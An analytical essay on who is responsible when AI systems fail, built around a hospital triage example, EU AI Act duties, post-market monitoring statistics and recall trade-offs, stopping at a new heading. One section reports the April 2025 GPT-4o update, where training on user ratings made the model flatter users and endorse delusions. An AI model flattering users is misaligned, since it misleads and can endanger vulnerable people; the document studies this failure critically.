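Suppose instead that the model firm changes the model without notice, as it may have done over the weekend. The hospital cannot test a change it has not heard about, so most of the duty to test moves to the model firm. The triage company keeps a share because it chose to build on a model that someone else could alter. It could demand notice in its contract, and it could run a few hundred old notes with known correct rankings through the tool every night to catch unannounced changes by morning. The hospital still has the same duty to respond to its nurses, because they did not need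 to know the cause to send their messages.

If the nurse has time to think and ranks a patient as less urgent than the tool did, she is responsible for that decision. But if nurses across the hospital override one ranking in five, the developers and the hospital have evidence of a fault and must investigate it. The hospital may also allow overrides but make them impractical. If a nurse must write a justification each time, with a full waiting room, she will mostly accept the ranking, and the hospital will have kept control of the decision while appearing to give it to her.

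Developers have not always been careful about what they leave to users. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six thought ethics was useful to their organisation, but all said their development practices did not take it into account. Although most could name something their company did to limit harm, the researchers concluded that the developers left the main responsibility to the user, such as the doctor who acts on a system's output. The developers also saw little reason to show users how the systems worked. One remarked that workers in a paper plant "don't really know what happens inside the system", and did not think they needed to. These attitudes are hard to reconcile, because users can catch only the errors they know how to recognise.

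The six interviews are from 2019, but more recent remarks suggest that some developers still count on the public, though now to find faults. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, quotes Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, as saying that "the entire planet is red-teaming it for you for free". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Hilbert replies that it isn't free, because somebody suffers the harm that reveals the fault.

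### Provider and deployer in the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties mainly by role. A provider of a high-risk system must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out. These requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider must also monitor the system once it is in use and report serious incidents.

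The deployer has fewer duties, and they concern how it uses the system. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* says it must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it. The overseer with forty patients and no power to overrule the system does not meet this requirement. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds duties to monitor the system, look after data quality and, if a risk appears, inform the relevant parties and suspend use. The Act therefore requires the hospital to stop using a dangerous tool, and the IT manager's inaction could put the hospital in breach.

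The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before deploying a high-risk AI system in the workplace. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, deployers must also tell people when high-risk AI is used in decisions about them, which would include the patients.

These rules barely cover the nurse, because the hospital is the deployer. Lawmakers thus avoided the habit Vakkuri and colleagues found of leaving final responsibility with the user.

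### When the duties start

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now begin in December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, and in August 2028 for AI that is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of one. The Commission may also limit some of the duties for such products, which include medical devices, where the product's safety law protects people equally well.

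Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption also covers later copies of a system, so if the triage company lawfully supplies one hospital before the deadline, it can go on supplying others with the same unchanged design.

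This gives the company a reason to leave a dangerous tool unchanged, because redesigning it may bring on the full list of duties, which the company may otherwise escape. The postponement does not change what the company morally owes its patients, who face the same danger in 2027 as in 2028.

Firms that put new general-purpose models on the market have had obligations since August 2025, and those with older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers and deployers must also already help their staff learn to understand AI. The 2026 amendments softened this duty, so neither has to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

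### How a deployer becomes the provider

The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways in which a deployer such as a hospital, or anyone else, can become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on the system, although a contract may allocate the duties differently. It can give a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot. Or it can substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk after the change.

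A substantially modified system counts as new and needs its own conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A hospital that fine-tunes its triage tool might therefore take on all of a provider's duties, consistent with the principle that duties fall on whoever controls the system.

Whether a deployer that changes a system takes on the developer's duties depends heavily on what the original assessment covered. Schnurr (2026) gives examples in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In one, a retailer uses a tool to screen job applicants and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through settings that the vendor provides. The retailer has not changed the code or the training data, but the tool may now carry different risks. In another variant, the retailer retrains the tool on the past year's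 applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.

Changes that the provider foresaw and assessed probably aren't substantial. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore pay for a broad first assessment, which leaves customers free to adjust the tool, or do a narrower, cheaper one and leave whoever makes the next change to pay for reassessment. Small changes can also add up, so Schnurr suggests that regulators might periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial change.

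The rule can move duties to a party that lacks the capacity to carry them out. Once the hospital becomes the provider, the triage company stops being the provider of that system. In June 2026 Schnurr complained that nobody had yet settled how much help the first provider owed the new one. The July amendments partly settled this. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the help must include technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where relevant.

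A first provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the firm behind a general chatbot included such a statement in its terms, a hospital that used the chatbot for triage anyway would get no help under this rule. Morally, that is fair only if the firm means what it says. If its sales staff court hospitals while its terms forbid medical use, the firm benefits from that use while avoiding the duty to help.

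Changes to the underlying model can also leave duties unclear. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change is large enough to create a new model. For smaller changes, neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must make sure that the modified model complies. Each party can then reasonably believe that updating the model's documentation is the other's job, which is what went wrong in the triage example.

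### Longer supply chains

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) argued that many AI systems depend on a series of firms linked by flows of data, and that discussions of accountability should cover the whole series. It described an "accountability horizon" beyond which a party cannot see who else is involved. In the triage tool's short supply chain, the hospital knows the triage company but may not know which model firm the company uses, and it almost certainly doesn't know who labelled that firm's training data.

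One of Schnurr's examples shows how this can hurt patients even if every firm does its job well. A hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors. The first scores each patient's risk before surgery. Two others use that score, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and one to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had declared the update in advance, so it is unlikely to count as a substantial modification. But the same score now means something different, and the ward alarm may become less reliable although nobody has altered it.

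Only the hospital knows how the four systems fit together, so it should test the combination after each update. It can do this only if it learns of the updates. According to Schnurr, the Act contains little about how firms in a chain should notify one another and does not seem to require someone who modifies a system to tell the original provider.

A practical remedy is for each party to demand notice of changes from its suppliers and pass it on to its customers, since it at least knows who they are. The Act partly supports this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with most of its suppliers on information and assistance. Cobbe, Veale and Singh's work suggests that contracts can only do so much, because a few very large firms supply many of the services on which others build. A hospital or a small triage company will usually have to accept such a firm's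 standard terms, so the law should require suppliers to give notice.

### Does responsibility follow intention?

Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, proposes holding every party, from developer to user, responsible according to how specific its intention was and what harm it could foresee. Machine learning always starts from a goal that a person has chosen, and people make further choices at every later stage, so Hilbert treats an AI system's output as a composite of human intentions.

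The account has five layers. In the triage case, the model's developer decides what the model should learn to do (layer 0) and trains it (layer 1). The triage company and the hospital choose the setting, the instructions and the safeguards (layer 2). The nurse types the note (layer 3). Layer 4 is the continuing duty to watch for harm and correct it. For each layer, a court would ask whether the conduct was the party's own, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility the party should bear.

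Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of the die does not choose each roll, but is responsible for the range of possible results because they chose its shape. The common excuse that nobody at the company chose the harmful words therefore fails. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which Hilbert calculates to be 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users. OpenAI knows that it is serving a very large group of vulnerable people, even though it cannot know which conversations will go badly.

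One could object that intention matters less here than the title suggests. Many language models are first trained to predict the next word, and that shared goal doesn't explain why one of them misjudges chest pain. The grading depends on foreseeability and control, two of the familiar grounds under another name.

Foreseeability also depends on how one describes the harm. Everyone could foresee that a triage tool would sometimes be wrong, but hardly anyone could foresee that one weekend's update would misread terse notes about heart attacks. Hilbert wants responsibility judged at "the appropriate level of generality", which leaves open the hardest question of which level is appropriate. A workable test is whether someone could have worked out from the description what precaution to take. "A new version may read short notes differently" passes, because the triage company could infer from it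 that it should test short notes.

Hilbert's account is weakest on duties after release. The table assigns layer 4 to end users, consumers and operators, but not developers, although elsewhere the article compares a company's duty to monitor its AI with a parent's duty to supervise a child after a complaint. For a hosted system, the comparison is right and the table should add developers to layer 4, because they can see and stop more than any user can. In the die example, Hilbert suggests that a clear warning might shift responsibility from the maker to the user, but a patient injured by a triage tool never sees the warning. Hilbert has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.

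### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Singhal, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, criticises the frameworks in which leading AI companies set danger thresholds and promise safeguards for any model that crosses one. Singhal argues that a misbehaving model, often said to have "gone rogue", has crossed a line that people drew. The model's judgement comes from the people who produced its data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles, and blaming the model alone leaves them out.

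Singhal argues that the companies' frameworks follow the model of computer security rather than safety. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and what is tolerable depends on society's current values. In computer security, the owner of a system writes a policy and then enforces it. Meta, for instance, commits to going ahead only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels, but Meta judges what is acceptable. OpenAI likewise set the "critical" threshold that GPT-6 Astra crossed, and decided which safeguards were enough to release it.

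Singhal considers the objection that these frameworks already assess the risks of deployment and assign responsibility within the company. The reply is that they are a reasonable place to start, but the developer still picks the risks, sets the thresholds and approves its own safeguards. This seems right given the grounds for assigning duties. Developers' control and knowledge are reasons to give them the work of testing and correcting. Their benefit is a reason to make them pay, but also a reason not to let them decide how much danger other people should accept.

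Defenders of the frameworks have a better reply than the one Singhal considers. Nobody has published society's tolerance for AI risk, so developers have to use some threshold in the meantime, and publishing it at least lets critics challenge it. Singhal also does not settle how well the frameworks work in practice, and so does not show that a regulator's thresholds would prevent more harm.

Singhal goes too far in proposing that a developer that keeps its methods closed should answer for every reported effect of its model unless it can show that the model was not to blame. A company with complete logs can fairly be required to show what its model wrote, but it is much less able to show what then happened in an emergency department it has never seen.

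A better division separates measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. For the triage tool, the limit that matters most is how many heart attacks in every thousand it may rank as non-urgent. The triage company can measure how many the tool does rank that way and explain the trade-offs of a lower limit, but it should not set the limit. The hospital should not set it alone either, since it saves money by using the tool. Patients bear the risk, so they or their representatives should have a say before the hospital starts using the tool, and again whenever an update changes how many heart attacks it ranks as non-urgent.

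## Watching a system in use and recognising a defect

Patients or their representatives can set a limit on missed heart attacks only if they can find out how many the triage tool misses. Tests before release give a first estimate, but a tool with a perfect test result may still fail more often than most people would guess.

### What a perfect test score proves

Suppose a developer tests a system 10,000 times and it never fails. The true failure rate may be zero, or it may be just low enough for the system to have got through by luck. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value that remains is the solution of

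(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 3 in 10,000.

At that rate, a system used a million times a day fails 300 times a day. If users report 1 per cent of failures, the developer receives an average of three reports a day, and none on about one day in twenty. A single hospital using the system for 200 patients a day would have a failure about every 17 days and, at the same reporting rate, one report every four or five years.

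The 300 failures are an upper limit, not a forecast. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need three million clean trials. That may be feasible if software can mark the answers, but it isn't if a doctor has to judge each one. The clean trials also apply only to the version the developer tested, so the count starts again after an update.

The rule also relies on two assumptions that can each be wrong: that the trials resemble real use, and that the testers would recognise a failure if they saw one.

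### How use differs from testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) distinguishes three layers of evaluation: a system's capabilities, people's interaction with it, and its wider effects on society. Most tests concern capabilities, such as whether the system produces false statements. Whether people believe those statements depends on who uses the system and how it presents them, and the effect on public knowledge depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. Testing the triage tool on old patient records can show whether it ranks notes correctly, but not whether a tired nurse will catch a wrong ranking or whether hospitals will employ fewer triage nurses once they have the tool.

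Developers can release AI medical devices without much evidence from use. In the United States, the FDA clears nearly all AI-enabled devices through the 510(k) route. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but need not run a prospective trial on patients. Few cleared devices have been tested on patient outcomes, according to a 2026 article titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review which found that even AI programs with strong pre-release data "frequently" perform worse in varied clinical settings.

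In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched all 950 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list to its recall database (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. Makers began 79 of the 182 recalls (43.4 per cent) within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Only about 3.4 per cent of the 950 devices had a recall in that first year.

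The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggested that investors may push public companies to launch too soon. But their model did not adjust for how many units each maker had sold, and a fault in a widely used device is more likely to appear and be noticed. They also left out software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls, so they probably undercounted faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it could not confirm the numbers.

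A later analysis makes the link between missing validation and recalls less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which their makers had recalled, after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent for those with one. After adjustment for other features, devices whose records lacked information on such a study had an estimated 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference.

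Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's database of adverse events and the safety notices of 18 European countries. They found no entries in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by maker and device name, which may have missed some entries. If it did not, somebody found the faults in about half of these devices without the problems appearing in the public records meant for them.

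### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this problem got through testing.

Late in training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce answers that score higher. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

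Before OpenAI launched the update, its tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', and the group seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that this one "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. The company had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the good test results, and it decided to launch.

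More tests of the same kind would probably not have helped. The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped make the model sycophantic, and users who enjoy being flattered don't report it as a failure.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users soon complained of excessive flattery, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI monitored feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version had been in service for about five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

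In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the explanation "relatively thin". In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI admitted that its pre-launch checks had included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's own rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were poorly suited to a model that harmed well-meaning ones. OpenAI had also been slow to recognise how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

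The company had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it conceded that its release notes gave too little information about the changes. It promised to announce even small updates, to add tests for sycophancy, and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

OpenAI began the rollback three days after the full release, which is fast. It helped that the company could restore the earlier version and that the fault was obvious enough for users to complain publicly. A slightly less flattering model might have stayed in service for months.

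### A monitoring plan for the triage tool

People on social media won't expose a wrong ranking shown to a nurse, so the triage company needs to look for faults more deliberately. The model firm, the company and the hospital each hold part of the record, and they must be able to link their logs. A shared case number would let the company connect a ranking with the model version that produced it and the patient's eventual diagnosis. The hospital should log outcomes for every patient, including those who gave up waiting and went home, since some of them may have had heart attacks there.

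The parties then have to agree which harms to count. The tool can hurt people by missing emergencies, but also by ranking minor cases too high and making others wait. The plan should include near misses, in which a nurse catches a wrong ranking in time, because they come from the same faults as injuries and are likely to be much more common. The company should also count errors separately for groups that the tool may treat differently, such as children.

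A count of incidents means little without the exposure, which is the amount of use over which they occurred. If the number of patients triples and missed heart attacks double, the tool has become safer per patient. The choice of exposure can also hide a fault. Suppose a hospital sees 200 patients a day, ten of them with chest pain, and the tool misjudges one of those ten and nobody else. The figure to watch is the 10 per cent error rate among patients with chest pain, which is hidden if the hospital only measures that the tool is right for 99.5 per cent of all patients.

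The company should decide before release how many incidents will trigger an investigation, because afterwards somebody will be able to find an innocent explanation for every bad month. Suppose that the hospitals using the tool normally miss an average of ten heart attacks a month between them, with the number varying by chance, and that a bad update would double the average to 20.

| Investigate if the month's total reaches | False alarms when nothing has changed | Chance of catching a doubled rate in the first month |
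|---|---|---|
| 16 | One in about 20 months | 84 per cent |
| 20 | One in about 24 years | 53 per cent |

The lower threshold is better here. A false alarm takes the company a few days' work, while each month that a doubling goes undetected leads to about ten more missed heart attacks. Some events, such as the death of a patient ranked non-urgent, should be enough on their own to prompt an investigation.

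Monthly totals come too late to catch a problem like the weekend update. Nurses' overrides are a cruder measure, but the hospital can see them within minutes and compare each day's count with the usual number. The company can also make up for poor reporting by having a doctor re-rank a random sample of patients. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 300 of these cases would suggest that the error rate is below about 1 per cent.

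Patients can't complain about a ranking they don't know exists. The hospital could say on discharge letters that software helped set the order of treatment, and give a phone number for patients and relatives. Callers shouldn't have to prove that the tool was at fault, because only someone with the case number and the logs can check. The hospital must forward complaints to the triage company, which may have had similar ones from elsewhere.

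None of this helps if the messages go to someone who just files them, such as the hospital's IT manager. For developers of the most capable general models, the EU's code of practice separates responsibility for overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the people with these responsibilities need staff, money, computing power and access to information. A hospital's plan can be simpler. It should name one person who must respond to a signal, a deputy, a deadline in hours, and a default if neither responds, such as sending every chest-pain patient straight to a doctor until someone decides on a remedy.

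### What Article 72 asks for

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the risks and the kind of technology. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, must analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The data can come from deployers or other sources, but the duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities.

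The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. If another EU product law already requires monitoring, as one does for medical devices, the provider can add the AI elements to its existing plan, as long as the protection is equivalent.

The older text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* required the Commission to adopt a binding template for every monitoring plan by February 2026. The July 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. In the preamble, the European Union argued that providers could then tailor monitoring to their own organisations, which is reasonable because a triage tool and a recruitment tool need different plans. But Article 72 does not mention thresholds, complaints from affected people or a named person who must act, so a provider might leave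 these out, although they are the parts of a plan most likely to force a decision.

It is also unclear who the monitoring duty applies to today. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives 2 August 2026 as the duty's start date for AI in certain regulated products. But the rules that classify such systems as high-risk do not apply until August 2028, so a provider probably could not break the duty before then.

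A general chatbot such as ChatGPT would usually fall outside Article 72 because it is not a high-risk system, but Commission officials seem to expect monitoring more widely. On 31 July 2026, after hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, they said AI developers should have tools to watch their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

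### Who notices faults first

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz tried to measure how much monitoring happens in practice. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They kept the 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that concerned governance after release, excluding scams, deliberate misuse and other less relevant cases. They then searched the reports for evidence that anyone had met the requirements of the AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary American framework.

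Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5 per cent, through their own monitoring. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits. The researchers who studied the incidents found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes in 77.1 per cent of cases. They recorded a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5 per cent, usually after outside pressure.

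These figures cover only failures that became public. If a company finds a fault and fixes it quickly, no journalist writes about it and it never enters the database. The share of faults that companies find themselves could therefore be far above 5 per cent.

The researchers also coded the reports automatically, largely by looking for keywords. A news story may not mention monitoring even if the company did it, and a word such as "suspension" can appear because critics demanded one. Mumtaz and colleagues did not check the coding against expert judgements and listed this as future work. Most of the incidents also happened before Article 72 could have applied, so the 77.1 per cent figure at best measures how often evidence was missing, not how often the law was broken.

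Mumtaz and colleagues found that 87.5 per cent of the incidents that organisations detected internally complied at least partly with Article 72, against 5.3 per cent of the others. They concluded that internal monitoring may be the most valuable single improvement. The comparison is weak evidence for this because they scored compliance partly by how the incident was detected, so an organisation that found its own fault scored better almost by definition. The sample was also small, with only 24 internally detected incidents, 21 of which counted as complying. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledged the small number, and the possibility that well-run organisations both monitor more and comply more.

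Internal monitoring may well be as useful as they believe, but this comparison can't show that. The finding that outsiders discover most of the AI failures that become public is more robust, though the exact percentage is less reliable. This is a good reason to give outsiders somewhere to report failures.

### Monitoring and privacy

A triage note may mention an abortion, a drug habit or a violent husband. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. If they learn that a company reads their conversations, some may stop asking for help, including those in most danger. But the harm from the sycophantic GPT-4o happened in such conversations, and a developer that looked at none of them could have found it only through complaints.

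EU data protection law still applies to personal data that companies process under the amended AI Act, so the Act doesn't settle this conflict in favour of monitoring. A new provision, Article 4a, lets providers and deployers use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, disguise identities where possible, not share the data with other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. A hospital relying on this provision could not send the triage company its patients' ethnic backgrounds. It could compare error rates itself and send only the totals, though totals are less helpful for working out why the tool fails.

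A developer can use the rule of three to estimate roughly how many notes it can justify reading. Showing that a fault affects fewer than 1 in 100 notes takes about 300 faultless notes, so nobody needs to read them all, but showing that it affects fewer than 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Searching for rare faults therefore intrudes most on privacy and is justified only when the harm would be severe. Software can do much of the scanning, with people reading only the notes it flags and a small random sample to check what it misses.

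Monitoring an AI system is easier to defend when it is a hospital tool than when it is a chatbot. The patient has already given the hospital her details so that it can treat her safely, and checking the tool serves the same purpose. A chatbot user has usually not agreed to anything similar. The chatbot's developer should at least explain what it reads, and it should not reuse safety data for advertising. A company that already keeps conversations to train its models cannot plausibly say that privacy prevents it from checking them for harm.

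### When failing to look is blameworthy

Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. A driver who hits a cyclist he couldn't see in sudden fog may be blameless, but a driver who couldn't see the cyclist because he hadn't cleaned his windscreen for a month is not. The second driver was at fault as soon as he set off, and would have been even on an empty road.

Whether ignorance of a fault excuses a developer depends on what it had reason to suspect, how much work checking would have taken, and whether checking would probably have revealed the fault. The triage company knew that nurses write in abbreviations and that the model firm updates its model. A nightly check on old notes would have taken little work and would have exposed the problem with chest pain. If the company didn't do this, it can't plead ignorance. Ignorance is easier to excuse when a fault appears only if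 two rare conditions coincide, because reasonable monitoring might miss it for years.

OpenAI did not test the update for sycophancy, though it had reason to. Its staff had discussed the risk, its own rules discouraged the behaviour, and its testers had noticed that something was off. If nobody had raised a concern about this update, the omission would have been excusable, because a developer must choose which of hundreds of possible faults to test for, and the right choice looks obvious in hindsight. Once the testers had raised concerns, OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days and asked them what was bothering them. It deserves some blame for not doing so, and some credit for monitoring the model closely over the weekend and publishing what it had missed.

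Blaming companies for the faults they find can discourage them from looking. A developer that examines its logs and publishes twelve faults will look worse than a competitor that keeps no logs and publishes none. Regulators and customers can reduce the incentive not to look by asking any company that reports no faults how many cases it examined. If it examined 30, its system could still fail in almost 10 per cent of cases.

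## Deciding whether to warn, restrict or recall

By Thursday morning in the triage example, the hospital knows that the tool ranked a heart attack as non-urgent and that two nurses had complained about its rankings. It may not yet know that the weekend update caused the error. The hospital and the triage company still have to decide that day what to do with the tool, and it helps to take the questions in a fixed order.

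They should start by asking how bad the harm is, because a death justifies steps that a badly formatted note does not. They then need to know how often it happens relative to the number of patients exposed, and whether the nurses did better before they had the tool. After that they should ask how sure they are that the tool is at fault, and who bears the harm.

Those responsible should judge how serious the harm is before they compare remedies, because someone who starts with the burden of a recall will be tempted to play down the harm. They should then ask what each remedy would prevent, what burdens it would impose and on whom. For a faulty hospital triage tool, a warning is easy to issue but prevents little if a nurse with forty patients has no time to act on it. Sending every chest-pain patient straight to a doctor would prevent most of the known harm but make other patients wait longer.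 A rollback helps only if the update introduced the fault. Switching the tool off removes the danger whatever the cause, but is the most disruptive remedy if the hospital has given up its old procedure.

### Weighing withdrawal against repair

Suppose a group of clinics uses a triage tool for 100,000 patients a month. Because of a defect, the tool causes serious harm to three more patients a month than the clinics' old procedure did. If the company that supplies the tool switches it off without notice, there will be a one-time total of five patients seriously harmed, because the clinics have dismantled the old procedure and their staff will have to improvise.

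If a repair takes t months, keeping the tool in service causes 3t harms and abrupt withdrawal causes 5. Withdrawal is therefore better if 3t > 5, which means the repair takes longer than 5/3, or about 1.7, months. This assumes that the repair works and that all the harms are equally serious.

The company can often do better by withdrawing the tool in phases. Suppose that the clinics need a month to retrain staff and bring back the old procedure, and that switching after that preparation causes one harm instead of five. The table compares the choices when a repair would take three months.

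| Choice | Harm from the defect | Harm from the switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool until the repair is ready | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Switch it off everywhere at once | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Give all clinics a month to prepare, then switch it off | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Let clinics leave steadily over the month, as each is ready | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

If every clinic gets a month's notice, withdrawing the tool is better than waiting for a repair that will take more than 4/3 months (about 1.3). A clinic that is ready to leave should do so if the repair is more than a third of a month away, or about ten days. But a phased withdrawal leaves some patients exposed to the defect while others move. If the tool caused more than eight extra harms a month, even a steady phased withdrawal would result in more than five harms, and the company should switch the tool off at once.

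The calculation can mislead when the repair estimate is too optimistic. Suppose the company says every month that the repair is one month away. Each time, waiting appears to cause three harms and withdrawal five, so the clinics keep the tool, and after six months it has caused 18 harms. The clinics can avoid this by starting to rebuild the old procedure on the day they learn of the defect. After a month, switching would cause only one harm, so another promise of a repair next month would no longer be a good reason to wait.

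### Acting before the cause is known

A hospital can be justified in stopping use of a tool before engineers know why it failed. It needs only good reason to think that patients do worse with the tool than without it, and that the remedy would help. If errors rose on Saturday only at the hospitals that received the update, a rollback is justified even if nobody can yet explain how the new version misreads a note. The rollback is also a test, because errors that continue after it probably have another cause.

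How sure the hospital must be depends on the remedy. Let p be the probability that the tool is defective, B the harm a remedy would prevent if it is, and C the harm the remedy would cause either way. The remedy is worthwhile if p × B > C, that is, if p > C/B.

Sending chest-pain patients straight to a doctor might prevent two harms a month if the tool is defective, and cause 0.2 a month by delaying other people whether or not it is. The hospital should therefore do it if the probability of a defect is above 10 per cent. Abruptly withdrawing the tool in the example, with a repair six months away, would prevent 18 harms if the tool is defective and cause five either way, so it is justified only if the probability is above about 28 per cent. A hospital that puts the probability at 20 per cent should restrict the tool today and keep it in service while it investigates.

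If the hospital acts at such low probabilities, it will often act against a tool that turns out to be sound. Staff should expect these false alarms, or they will treat each one as a reason to ignore the next. The hospital can also update p quickly. A doctor who spends an afternoon re-ranking the week's chest-pain notes will learn more than a committee debating the nurses' two messages.

### When different people bear the harm

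So far the example treats the patients as interchangeable. Suppose the defect affects only children, who make up 5,000 of the 100,000 patients, and a repair will take one month. Keeping the tool in use would lead to three harms and withdrawing it abruptly would lead to five, so keeping it causes less harm in total. But it also exposes each child to a risk of 6 in 10,000 for the sake of other patients. If the company withdraws the tool and the five harms fall evenly on everyone, each patient's risk is 0.5 in 10,000, a twelfth of the risk to each child if the tool stays in use.

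Someone who puts the children's claim first will withdraw the tool, although two more people will then suffer serious harm, while someone who compares total harm will keep it. They disagree about whether many small risks can together outweigh a large one.

The company can often avoid this choice by restricting the tool. Taking only the children off it causes 0.25 harms instead of three or five, if the harm from switching is proportional to the number of patients switched. Restrictions therefore deserve more attention than they usually get. They fail when nobody can identify the people at risk beforehand, for instance because the fault depends on how patients describe their pain. The decision then depends on how much extra weight to give harm to people who get nothing in return. Counting that harm double raises three to six, which is more than five and reverses the result. The company should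 therefore agree on the weight with patients' representatives before a case arises, when nobody knows which option it will favour.

### GPT-4o and the people who relied on it

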